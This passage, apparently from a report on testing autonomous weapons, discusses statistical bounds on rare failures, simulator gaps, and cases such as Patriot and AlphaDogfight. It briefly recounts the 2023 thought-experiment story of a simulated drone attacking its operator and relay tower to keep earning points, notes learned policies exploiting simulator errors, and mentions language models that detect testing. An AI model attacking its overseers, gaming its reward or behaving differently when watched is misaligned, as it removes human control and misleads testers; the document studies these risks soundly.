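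Some results are encouraging. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reported a link between combinatorial coverage and test error for a classifier of handwritten digits, contrary to earlier criticism that no such link exists. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect of combinations they had not run. They altered inputs for five tasks, including reading traffic signs and detecting objects on the road. For each task, they measured how often a model stayed correct under each change alone and each pair of changes, such as darkening and blur, at five levels of severity. They then trained a second, simpler model on these results to predict how often the first would be correct under three or four changes at once. Its estimates, averaged over groups of tests, were off by less than 7% overall.

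Arif and colleagues predict average performance, which is useful for a manager who wants to know roughly how much a detector degrades in bad weather. But an average gives little information about rare failures. If a detector is right on 97% of blurred, dark images, the average doesn't show which images make up the other 3%. And if the prediction is off by even one percentage point, that is 100 images in a set of 10,000.

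*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) looks at individual cases instead of averages, and its results are less comforting. Wan and Wang gave four AI models 1,500 questions about photographs. They altered the photographs in five ways, such as blurring them, and the questions in five other ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This made 40 single changes and 400 pairs that combined a photograph change with a question change. They tested every question with all 440.

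For two of the models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the researchers then selected the questions that the model answered correctly both unaltered and under each of the 40 single changes. There were 540 such questions for one model and 658 for the other. Testing only single changes would have found no failures among these questions, but 29% and 26% of them, respectively, failed under at least one combination of changes. Chance variation explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers ran them again.

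Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each change as four factors and built covering arrays of 25 combinations that included every pair of values. On average, the arrays found 53% of the vulnerable questions for one model and 57% for the other. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68% in the same number of runs, and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%. But testing only at maximum strength would miss some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed under some milder combination.

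The study shows that covering pairs can leave many failures undiscovered in a learned system, even with very few factors. It does not refute the interaction rule, because with only four factors, no failure could involve more than four, and an array that covered all four would be the full set of 400 runs. The models were also fairly small, and they answered questions rather than steering anything.

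In the same data, on questions the model had answered correctly under each change alone, fewer than 0.6% of the runs with combined changes failed. The same blur and the same kind of typing error were harmless for most questions but caused wrong answers to a few. So whether the model failed also depended on the particular photograph and question, which the list of factors did not include.

For the munition, the corresponding factor is exactly what the camera sees, such as a particular radar from a particular angle beside a particular barn. The developers could add the view as a sixteenth condition, but it would have an enormous number of values instead of the five that each other condition has. To cover every combination of values for any six conditions, they would need at least 5^5 = 3,125 runs for each view. A million views would require more than three billion runs, and the munition's camera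 can capture far more than a million views during a half-hour patrol over farmland.

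## What passing runs say about rare behaviors

Testers who cannot cover every combination of conditions can draw scenarios at random and use the results to support a statistical claim, such as that the munition shows a given behavior less often than a stated rate.

Let B again be a dive on an emitter that is not an air-defense radar, and let p be the probability that the munition does B in a randomly drawn scenario. Suppose for now that testers draw scenarios according to the operating profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Suppose also that the runs are independent, so one run's result does not affect another's, and that the test oracle flags B whenever it occurs.

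### The zero-failure bound

The munition gets through one run without doing B with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p were 1 in 100, the munition would almost certainly do B at least once in 10,000 runs, so a clean record all but rules out a rate that high. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open, testers usually look for the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small, so the solution is roughly

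p = 3/n

This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, which medical researchers call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing it in 1983. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Ten thousand clean runs are therefore consistent with any rate of wrongful attacks from zero to 3 in 10,000. At the upper limit, a munition would make about 30 wrongful attacks in 100,000 sorties, or individual flights. The table below shows how this limit falls with more runs, and how long those runs would take on the slower simulator described earlier, which completes 480,000 a day.

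| Clean runs | Highest rate left open | Wrongful attacks in 100,000 sorties at that rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300 | 3 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 15 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 6 days |

A rare behavior is very unlikely to appear in a small batch of runs. If the munition does B once in 100,000 flights on average, the chance that B never appears in 10,000 runs is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%.

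The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000 or more, a batch of 10,000 runs will contain no failures at most 5% of the time. But developers can easily lose this protection without meaning to. Suppose they retrain a policy each time it fails and test the new version on a fresh batch, but every version has a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so after ten versions there is a 40% chance that at least one has passed. If the developers report only the final batch, its result will look like much stronger evidence than it is. Testing each version on the same 10,000 scenarios is even worse, because the developers may fit the policy to those scenarios.

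The bound is especially useful for finding unanticipated behavior because nobody needs to foresee why the munition might do B. A simulator records what every object really is, so a program can flag any dive on the wrong one. If no runs are flagged, that puts an upper limit on the combined rate of all such dives, including those with causes that no engineer has imagined. It doesn't limit the rate of behaviors the program wouldn't flag, such as circling low over a hospital before hitting a real radar.

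### Runs that resemble one another

Testers rarely write 10,000 scenarios from scratch. They might write 400 templates, such as a radar beside a barn with a truck passing, and have a program make 25 variants of each by changing the wind or the truck's timing. A munition that behaves well in one variant will probably behave well in the others, so 25 clean runs of variants from one template are weaker evidence than 25 clean runs of unrelated scenarios.

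Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they use a standard correction. If each template has m variants, and the results of two variants have correlation ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. A correlation of 0 means that variants have nothing to do with one another, and a correlation of 1 means that they always give the same result. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 10,000 runs are worth only about 2,900. The zero-failure bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000, which would allow about 100 wrongful attacks in 100,000 sorties instead of 30.

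Adding variants soon stops helping. According to the formula, even a million variants of each of the 400 templates, or 400 million runs, would be worth fewer than 4,000 independent runs. Doubling the number of templates would double the value of the runs, but people would have to think of the new templates or write a program that produces really different ones.

Statisticians designed this correction for averages, so it's only a rough guide when no failures occur. Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because all the results are the same. They could estimate it from something that does vary, such as how close the software's confidence came to the 90% at which it would have attacked the wrong emitter. Otherwise they have to assume a value. The most cautious choice is 1, which makes the 10,000 runs count as only 400 and raises the bound to 0.75%.

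### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Testers can also use the behaviors they saw to estimate how much they missed. Suppose they sort the 10,000 runs by what the munition did, such as diving at once, circling before diving, or following a road. Most runs fall into a few kinds, but 12 kinds each appear in exactly one run.

Suppose someone removes one run at random. Its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 runs only if it is one of those 12, so the chance of this is 12 in 10,000. The next run is in almost the same position, since it too will be compared with thousands of others, so it has about a 0.12% chance of showing a kind of behavior that has not appeared before. In general, the Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. It is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing.

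At that rate, about 120 of 100,000 sorties would show a kind of behavior that never appeared in testing. Most of these behaviors could be harmless, but a program manager who hears that all 10,000 runs passed will probably not expect 120 such flights.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this idea to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. He studied fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs in search of crashes. In one experiment, he ran a fuzzer on a widely used program for reading images and treated each path through the program's code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had each been followed by only one input, which gave a 7 in a million chance that the next input would reveal a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the fuzzer had still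 not found a crash, only 95 such paths remained, and the chance of finding a new path had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

Any input that causes a new kind of crash also follows a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using the estimate this way after a campaign that has exposed no errors. Böhme quotes Dijkstra's remark about the absence of bugs and replies that testing can show bugs to be absent "with a certain likelihood", but only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

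The method is harder to apply to the munition. Böhme's tool sorted inputs into kinds by the code each one executed, but a typical learned policy executes nearly all of its code in every run. Testers would have to sort the runs by behavior instead, and the estimate depends heavily on how finely they do so. If they count every slightly different flight path as a new kind, all 10,000 runs are unique and the estimate is 100%. If they only distinguish "attacked" from "did not attack", the estimate will probably be zero, which is too optimistic because it would mean that nothing new could ever happen.

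Chance adds further error. A repeat of the 10,000 runs might easily turn up 7 or 18 kinds seen once instead of 12. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the expected squared error after n runs is about 0.61/n for the least favorable mix of kinds. For 10,000 runs, this is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, several times the munition's estimate of 0.12%. The error is usually much smaller when few kinds are rare. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with less bias.

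Testers also have to be careful when a testing program chooses new inputs based on the results of earlier ones, as Böhme's fuzzer did. Ten minutes into one experiment, he predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the tested program's statements by 15 minutes. It covered 83.3%, because it had suddenly found a productive kind of input. Most of his other predictions were accurate to within about a percentage point.

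### The lowest failure rates

Some systems need much lower failure rates than a few thousand runs can establish. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer whose probability of failing on a 10-hour mission must be no higher than one in a billion, a typical requirement for life-critical systems. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1,141,550 years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take about 114 years.

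Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways to avoid such long tests. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In an experiment with one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

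Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version failed once in a million times, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult.

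Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean record. They considered someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, and calculated that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. By the same formula, a munition that has flown 10,000 sorties without a wrongful attack would have a 9% chance of flying 100,000 more without one. A tester with no prior opinion would have to see a billion clean hours before giving the system an even chance of another billion.

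A tester with strong prior reasons to trust the system could be more confident in it after the same test. However, Littlewood and Strigini found that a tester who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours without failure that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must essentially believe this before the test begins. That belief would have to come from other evidence, such as long experience with very similar systems, and testers have little such experience to draw on for a newly trained policy.

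Rare faults can also be very numerous. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Suppose the munition has 1,000 faults, each of which causes a wrongful attack once in 10 million flights. Together they cause about 10 wrongful attacks in 100,000 flights. If testers find and fix one of these faults, the total rate falls by only a thousandth. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous situations come in a great many rare kinds, developers of self-driving cars may not be able to afford to discover enough of them for high confidence.

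### Test miles for self-driving cars

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound is probably *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years.

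That is the best case. If the cars killed people at about the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that the cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Peter Ladkin said he was disappointed that the study did not mention Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same argument about aircraft more than two decades earlier. Another engineer, Phil Koopman, called the study dated. Strigini defended its conclusion in a message that Jones (2025) quoted there, saying it was right if accident-free miles are the only evidence and neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

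Other estimates also ran to billions of miles. For different safety targets, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists 5 billion from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. It criticizes the models behind these estimates and RAND's for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

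By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo was reporting 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). It was adding about 50 million more each quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), so it must have passed RAND's 275 million soon afterward. However, the RAND figure assumes no deaths over that distance, so the mileage alone does not establish the bound. At Waymo's current pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

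More common events are much easier to measure. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, enough for a useful comparison. According to Waymo's own figures, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

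Most of this evidence came from robotaxis that were already carrying passengers. Comparable evidence about a weapon could come only from combat, and some of the failures would be wrongful attacks.

### When a modest number is enough

Not every system needs a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology also protects their users from the enemy. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. They had to design the rest of the plant so that this failure rate was acceptable.

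According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, testers can show with 99% confidence that software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands on average if it handles about 46,000 demands without a failure. Engineers ran such a test on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England. They had tested this software intensively before the reactor was licensed, but not with demands in the proportions expected in real use, so those earlier tests could not directly support a failure rate. After weighing all the evidence, experts accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the one in 10,000 originally required.

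Ashmore (2014), then at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* for using such numbers more often. By his figures, 4.61 million tests without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence. He says much of the software built into larger machines is small enough to test millions of times, and some can be tested exhaustively. His team ran a control algorithm already in service through 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer would need less than a day to try every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals.

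Ashmore argues that even a rough estimate of a failure rate can improve a design. Suppose a system fails if one mechanical part breaks, which happens once in 100,000 uses, or if some software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails once in 100 uses. Engineers often enter an absurdly low failure rate for the software, such as 1 in 10^31, and conclude that they should improve the single part. But if they can only justify a rate of 1 in 100 for the software, it could fail together with its backup once in 10,000 uses, assuming the two fail independently. That is ten times as often as the single part breaks, so they should improve the software or its backup first.

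This is a good argument for calculating the bound for the munition, even if the result is only right to within a factor of ten. A manager who knows that the tests do not rule out 30 wrongful attacks in 100,000 sorties can compare that risk with others and decide where to spend the next month of work. Ashmore says the numbers hold only if the test hardware behaves like the real hardware, the requirements are correct, and the tests match actual use. He acknowledges that the approach is harder for software that runs continuously in real time, because the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours.

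### Billions of cheap runs

Simulation seems to make even that much testing feasible. The fast simulator described earlier finishes a half-hour patrol in one second, so 10,000 computers could run 864 million patrols a day. If those patrols were independent and none included a wrongful attack, the upper bound on the rate would be about 3.5 wrongful attacks per billion patrols. The same computers could complete Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in 23 days. Testing on this scale is plausible, since Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service was already generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 software projects.

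There are too many runs for people to check. At one minute per run, a person would need about 7,000 working years to review one day's output, so the oracle has to be a program. Even automatic checking can be slow. The oracle took up most of the time in Ashmore's tests, and without it, each core could have run about a million tests per second instead of 320.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the situations the simulator generates, at the frequencies it generates them. Littlewood warns that testers can't use results from one environment to predict how reliable a program will be in another. The simulator might generate a situation more or less often than it occurs in the real environment, or leave it out entirely.

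Both differences can be put into the zero-failure bound. Suppose that no situation in the simulator occurs more than w times as often in real use as it does there. Suppose also that a share u of real flights involve situations that the simulator never generates. Even if the munition behaves in every simulated situation exactly as it would in reality, n clean runs leave open a real rate of up to about

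3w/n + u

This is because correcting the frequencies can multiply the simulated rate by at most w, and the munition might misbehave on every flight in the missing situations. More runs shrink the first term, so with enough of them it is small even when w is large. If real radar crews use decoys 1,000 times as often as simulated ones do, a day of 864 million clean runs would still reduce the first term to about 3.5 in a million.

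Running more simulations does not reduce u. Suppose the simulator never generates a technician shutting down a weather radar as the munition approaches, and this happens on one real flight in 2,000. If the munition attacks every time, it will destroy about 50 weather radars in 100,000 sorties, whether the developers ran 10,000 passing simulations or 10 trillion.

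## What the simulation leaves out

The bound 3w/n + u assumes that the munition behaves in every simulated situation as it would in the real one. That assumption is false if the simulator models rain or radio waves incorrectly, even if it generates every situation as often as it occurs in reality. A simpler bound also covers such errors.

Think of each flight as a complete record of what was there, what the munition sensed and what it did. For any set of such records, one can compare its probability in simulation with its probability in real use. Let d be the largest difference for any set. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the simulator reproduces real use perfectly, and 1 if the two have nothing in common. The flights on which the munition does B are one such set, so

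field rate ≤ simulated rate + d

Suppose simulation shows that the munition does B at most once in a million flights, but the simulator omits or misrepresents 1% of real flights. If everything else matches, d is 1%, and the developers can guarantee only that the field rate is at most about 1%, or up to 1,000 wrongful attacks in 100,000 flights. If they run a thousand times as many simulations and never see B, the limit is still about 1%.

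The munition would reach this limit only if it attacked wrongly on every flight that the simulator fails to represent, which is unlikely. If it attacked wrongly on one in 50 of those flights, it would make about 20 wrongful attacks in 100,000 sorties. But the developers would need a reason to believe that rate, and they can't get one from simulated runs, which contain no data on those flights.

The simpler bound is also loose when the simulator gets frequencies wrong. If real radar crews use decoys on 15% of flights and simulated crews on 5%, d is at least 10%. The developers can get a tighter bound by correcting the frequencies with w, as before, and counting misrepresented flights in u along with missing ones. Either way, they can guarantee a rate of one in a million only if they know that the simulator omits or distorts fewer than one real flight in a million.

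### Conditions nobody listed

In February 2007, a group of F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and their computers crashed. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) reports that six aircraft lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications, but got home. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) puts the number at eight, and notes that everyone knew the date line existed, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. Any number of simulated missions over Nevada would have missed the fault, because none of them would have crossed the date line.

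In a deadlier example, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile on February 25, 1991. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a rounding error, as the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where the radar should look next for a target, the software converted this count to seconds, which introduced a small error because the computer could store only 24 binary digits. The error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. After 8 hours, it shifted the radar's search area by 55 meters. After about 20 hours, the shift was 137 meters, enough to lose a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and the shift was 687 meters.

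Engineers had designed the Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours at each site, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. In Saudi Arabia, it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at Mach 5. The shift was proportional to both the running time and the target's speed, so a covering array would easily have caught this two-factor failure, but only if someone had listed running time as a factor and included a value above 20 hours. If every simulated engagement had begun with a freshly started computer, all of them would have passed, however many were run.

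On February 11, the Army received Israeli data that showed the shift after eight hours. Officials thought this was unusual because they assumed other users did not run their batteries that long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on February 16, but did not calculate how long a battery could safely run without the correction. On February 21, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have removed the error in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

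The munition could have a similar problem. Its simulated patrols probably all begin at launch, but a real crew might leave it switched on in its launcher for two days before launching it.

### Policies that exploit their simulator

A simulator may also misrepresent the conditions it includes. Such errors are especially dangerous for a learned policy, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well in the simulator, including behavior that scores well only because of the error.

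Suppose the simulator omits the way hills block radio signals. Training might then produce a policy that flies the munition low behind a ridge, where it is safe from the defenders, while it tracks the radar through the rock. On a real flight, the munition would lose the signal behind the ridge and might dive on the next emitter it detected. Tests in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because signals pass through rock there.

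Training can exaggerate even small errors in the simulator. Suppose training compares 1,000 candidate policies, each of which would find the right target on 70% of real flights. The simulator's errors raise some scores and lower others, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring candidate will appear to succeed on about 86% of flights because its score has the largest upward error. A million more runs in that simulator will also give about 86%, because they contain the same errors.

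A second simulator, built by another team, might expose the mistake, but both teams might have left out the same thing. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs. A policy can also respond to cues that exist only in simulation, and some AI language models detect when someone is testing them.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, a learned policy from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot in all five dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) attributes its success over the other AI pilots to aggressive and very accurate head-on gun attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it flew straight at its opponents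 while firing and sometimes turned away less than 100 feet from a collision.

US training rules prohibit human pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or firing from head-on. In real combat, a pilot who destroys an enemy at such close range may also fly into the debris. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander calls the head-on gunshot a "low probability shot" because the pilot has only about three seconds to aim and fire.

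The simulator made the shot easier. It had no real gun model, according to *DARPA*, an Aviation Week article about the contest. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long. The AI pilot also had perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, so it never had to find its opponent with a radar or camera. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by another competitor, calls the simulator "high-fidelity" and says it used a flight dynamics model of the F-16. A simulator can model an aircraft's flight accurately and still model its gun and sensors very inaccurately.

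The policy also controlled the aircraft very precisely, so exploiting these simplifications may not fully explain why it won. The training rules would not apply in a real war, and Banger told Aviation Week that he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy. The tactic might work well in reality, but the contest could not show this because every test of it used the same cone and the same perfect information.

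DARPA later moved to live flights, in which an AI pilot flew a modified F-16 against one flown by a human. These flights tested the policies in real air, but the AI still did not have to find its opponent. According to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, the two aircraft exchanged information about their positions and movements over a data link, information that an enemy would not provide.

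### The 2023 drone story

A more famous example of unwanted behavior by a simulated weapon never happened. On June 1, 2023, the *Guardian* reported that an AI drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator. The drone supposedly earned points for destroying air defenses and attacked the operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. When its trainers penalized this, it reportedly attacked the control tower that relayed the operator's orders.

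The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had told the story, said he had been describing a thought experiment. Wood, who recounts the episode, argues that the behavior is still plausible and that the purpose of testing is to find such problems.

The problem in the story lies in the scoring rather than the simulator, and DeMay and colleagues describe a real version of it. During training, developers often give a policy extra rewards for behavior that experts consider good, and these rewards can encourage behavior nobody intended.

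If the Air Force had run the simulation, the behavior could have appeared only if the simulator had let the drone destroy the operator and the tower. Otherwise, the same policy would have kept attacking air defenses and passed the test.

### An enemy who adapts

Testers can correct the simulator's frequencies only if they know the real ones. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018) that the real frequencies are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". For example, nobody has good figures on how often technicians shut down weather radars in a country where war has not yet begun.

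An enemy makes this problem much worse, because how often a situation occurs then depends on how the weapon responds to it. Suppose a radar crew notices that the munition is more likely to attack emitters that go silent as it approaches. The crew can put a cheap transmitter beside a building it wants destroyed, such as a post held by the munition's own side, and switch it off as the munition approaches. The crew can therefore create, whenever it wants, a situation that was extremely rare in simulation.

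A day of 864 million clean runs shows that any such weakness appears in no more than about 3.5 of every billion simulated patrols. But if the weakness is exactly that rare and the enemy can trigger it on every flight, w is nearly 300 million, and the bound 3w/n + u rises to 100%. The rarity of the conditions in testing therefore gives no protection against an enemy who can find them and create them at will.

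Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for when an enemy tricks a weapon by exploiting its predictable behavior, without breaking into its software. The predictability that operators usually want in a weapon can therefore help the enemy too.

Opponents can adapt quickly. Banger changed his tactics within five dogfights, and by the last one he was surviving longer, though he still lost. The rules did not allow the AI pilot to learn during the contest. An army that captures an unexploded munition or watches a few hundred attacks has much more evidence to learn from. Each time the army changes its tactics, d changes too, so an estimate from last month's battles may already be wrong.

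### The aircraft shot down in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's procedures suited this war poorly. They were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense during a heavy missile attack, but in the 30-day campaign the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

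A system with the same error rate per sortie can look safe in one war and dangerous in another, depending on the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles. Suppose it mistakes one friendly sortie in 20,500 for a missile. In a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, it would make an average of 0.05 such mistakes, so probably none. In a war with nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, it would make an average of two. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, would then be against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported the same share for 2003 and described it as unacceptable.

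The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time, when a Patriot battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

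A tester could have listed each of these conditions separately, but the aircraft was lost because they occurred together. Testers who assume that the identification equipment works, or that the battery has its radios, will rarely simulate the combination.

A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 on April 2. According to Scharre, the battery detected an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, which may have come from using radars in a nonstandard arrangement. The operator put the system into its "ready" state without realizing or remembering that it would then fire automatically. The interceptor hit the F/A-18 for reasons that remain unclear. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. That may be fair, but the operators were responding to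 a kind of false track that a simulator would not produce if it modeled each radar in isolation.

Some of the danger was known before the war. The Defense Science Board said that many training exercises had shown how poorly the identification system performed, and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed the problem. Philip Coyle, who oversaw Pentagon weapons testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that the Patriot had also targeted friendly aircraft on the test range. Better simulation would not have helped with this part of the problem, because tests had already revealed it and the Army went to war without sufficiently fixing it.

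### Changes after the test

The Army changed the Patriot's software in the months before the 1991 war and six times during it. Each installation shut a battery down for at least an hour or two.

When developers change the munition, they may have to update the simulator as well as rerun the tests. If they install a more sensitive receiver, they need a new model of it, which may introduce new errors. The world can also change while the weapon stays the same, for example when a country replaces its weather radars with ones that transmit differently.

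Delaying every update until testing is complete is not necessarily safer. At Dhahran, the old software had the dangerous fault, and the new version arrived ten days after its release. Someone has to weigh the known fault against any new faults the update might introduce.

Weapons that keep learning after they are fielded are even harder to test. Sparrow and colleagues say it is difficult even to predict what states such a system could reach. If 1,000 drones each learn from their own missions, there will soon be 1,000 slightly different policies, none identical to the one that passed the tests. The paper suggests letting systems learn in the field but act on what they have learned only after someone has examined it. This would restore some control but remove much of the speed that makes learning in the field attractive.

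### Behavior that occurs and still passes

Even in a perfect simulator, a run can pass despite unanticipated behavior, such as a munition circling a hospital before it hits a real radar. Researchers call this the test oracle problem. It is hard to solve because testers cannot write a rule against a behavior that no one has thought of.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, give the example of a delivery vehicle on a factory site that reaches every destination without a collision but repeats its path so precisely that it wears away the grass. A person watching might notice this and add a new requirement, but a program that checks only for collisions and late deliveries would not detect it. Harel and colleagues conclude that automatically capturing unexpected behavior appears impossible without adequately specifying what counts as unexpected.

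A weapon can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. In another of their examples, the vehicle drives between two posts that are just far enough apart. The run passes, but the vehicle may have misidentified one of the posts, and the same mistake could cause a crash elsewhere. The munition might also hit the correct radar only because the radar happened to go silent as the munition approached. An oracle that checks only what was hit would count this run as evidence that the munition recognizes radars.

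Testers can look for such cases by recording what the software computed as well as what the weapon did. Sparrow and colleagues argue that this is necessary because testers cannot otherwise tell whether a weapon misperceived its surroundings or perceived them correctly and selected a bad action. However, a learned policy's internal records are hard to interpret, and someone still has to decide which computations would be wrong.

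People can also watch a sample of runs, but at one minute per run, one person can watch only about 480 in an eight-hour day. If a strange behavior occurs in one run in 10,000, it has only about a 5% chance of appearing in that sample, and the viewer might not notice it even then.

Another option is a program that flags runs unlike the others. This can help find rare oddities, but it can miss unanticipated behavior that is common across runs. If the munition circles low over hospitals in every run that includes one, the program may treat that as normal. Harel and colleagues call for better tools that would produce short descriptions of any behavior the specification and tests do not mention, so that people could review the descriptions instead of the runs.

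### When every copy has the same flaw

Scharre argues that militaries should consider both how likely an autonomous weapon is to fail and how much damage it could do before anyone can stop it. He calls the latter its damage potential. It depends on the weapon's armament, its range, how fast it attacks and how long it takes a person to intervene.

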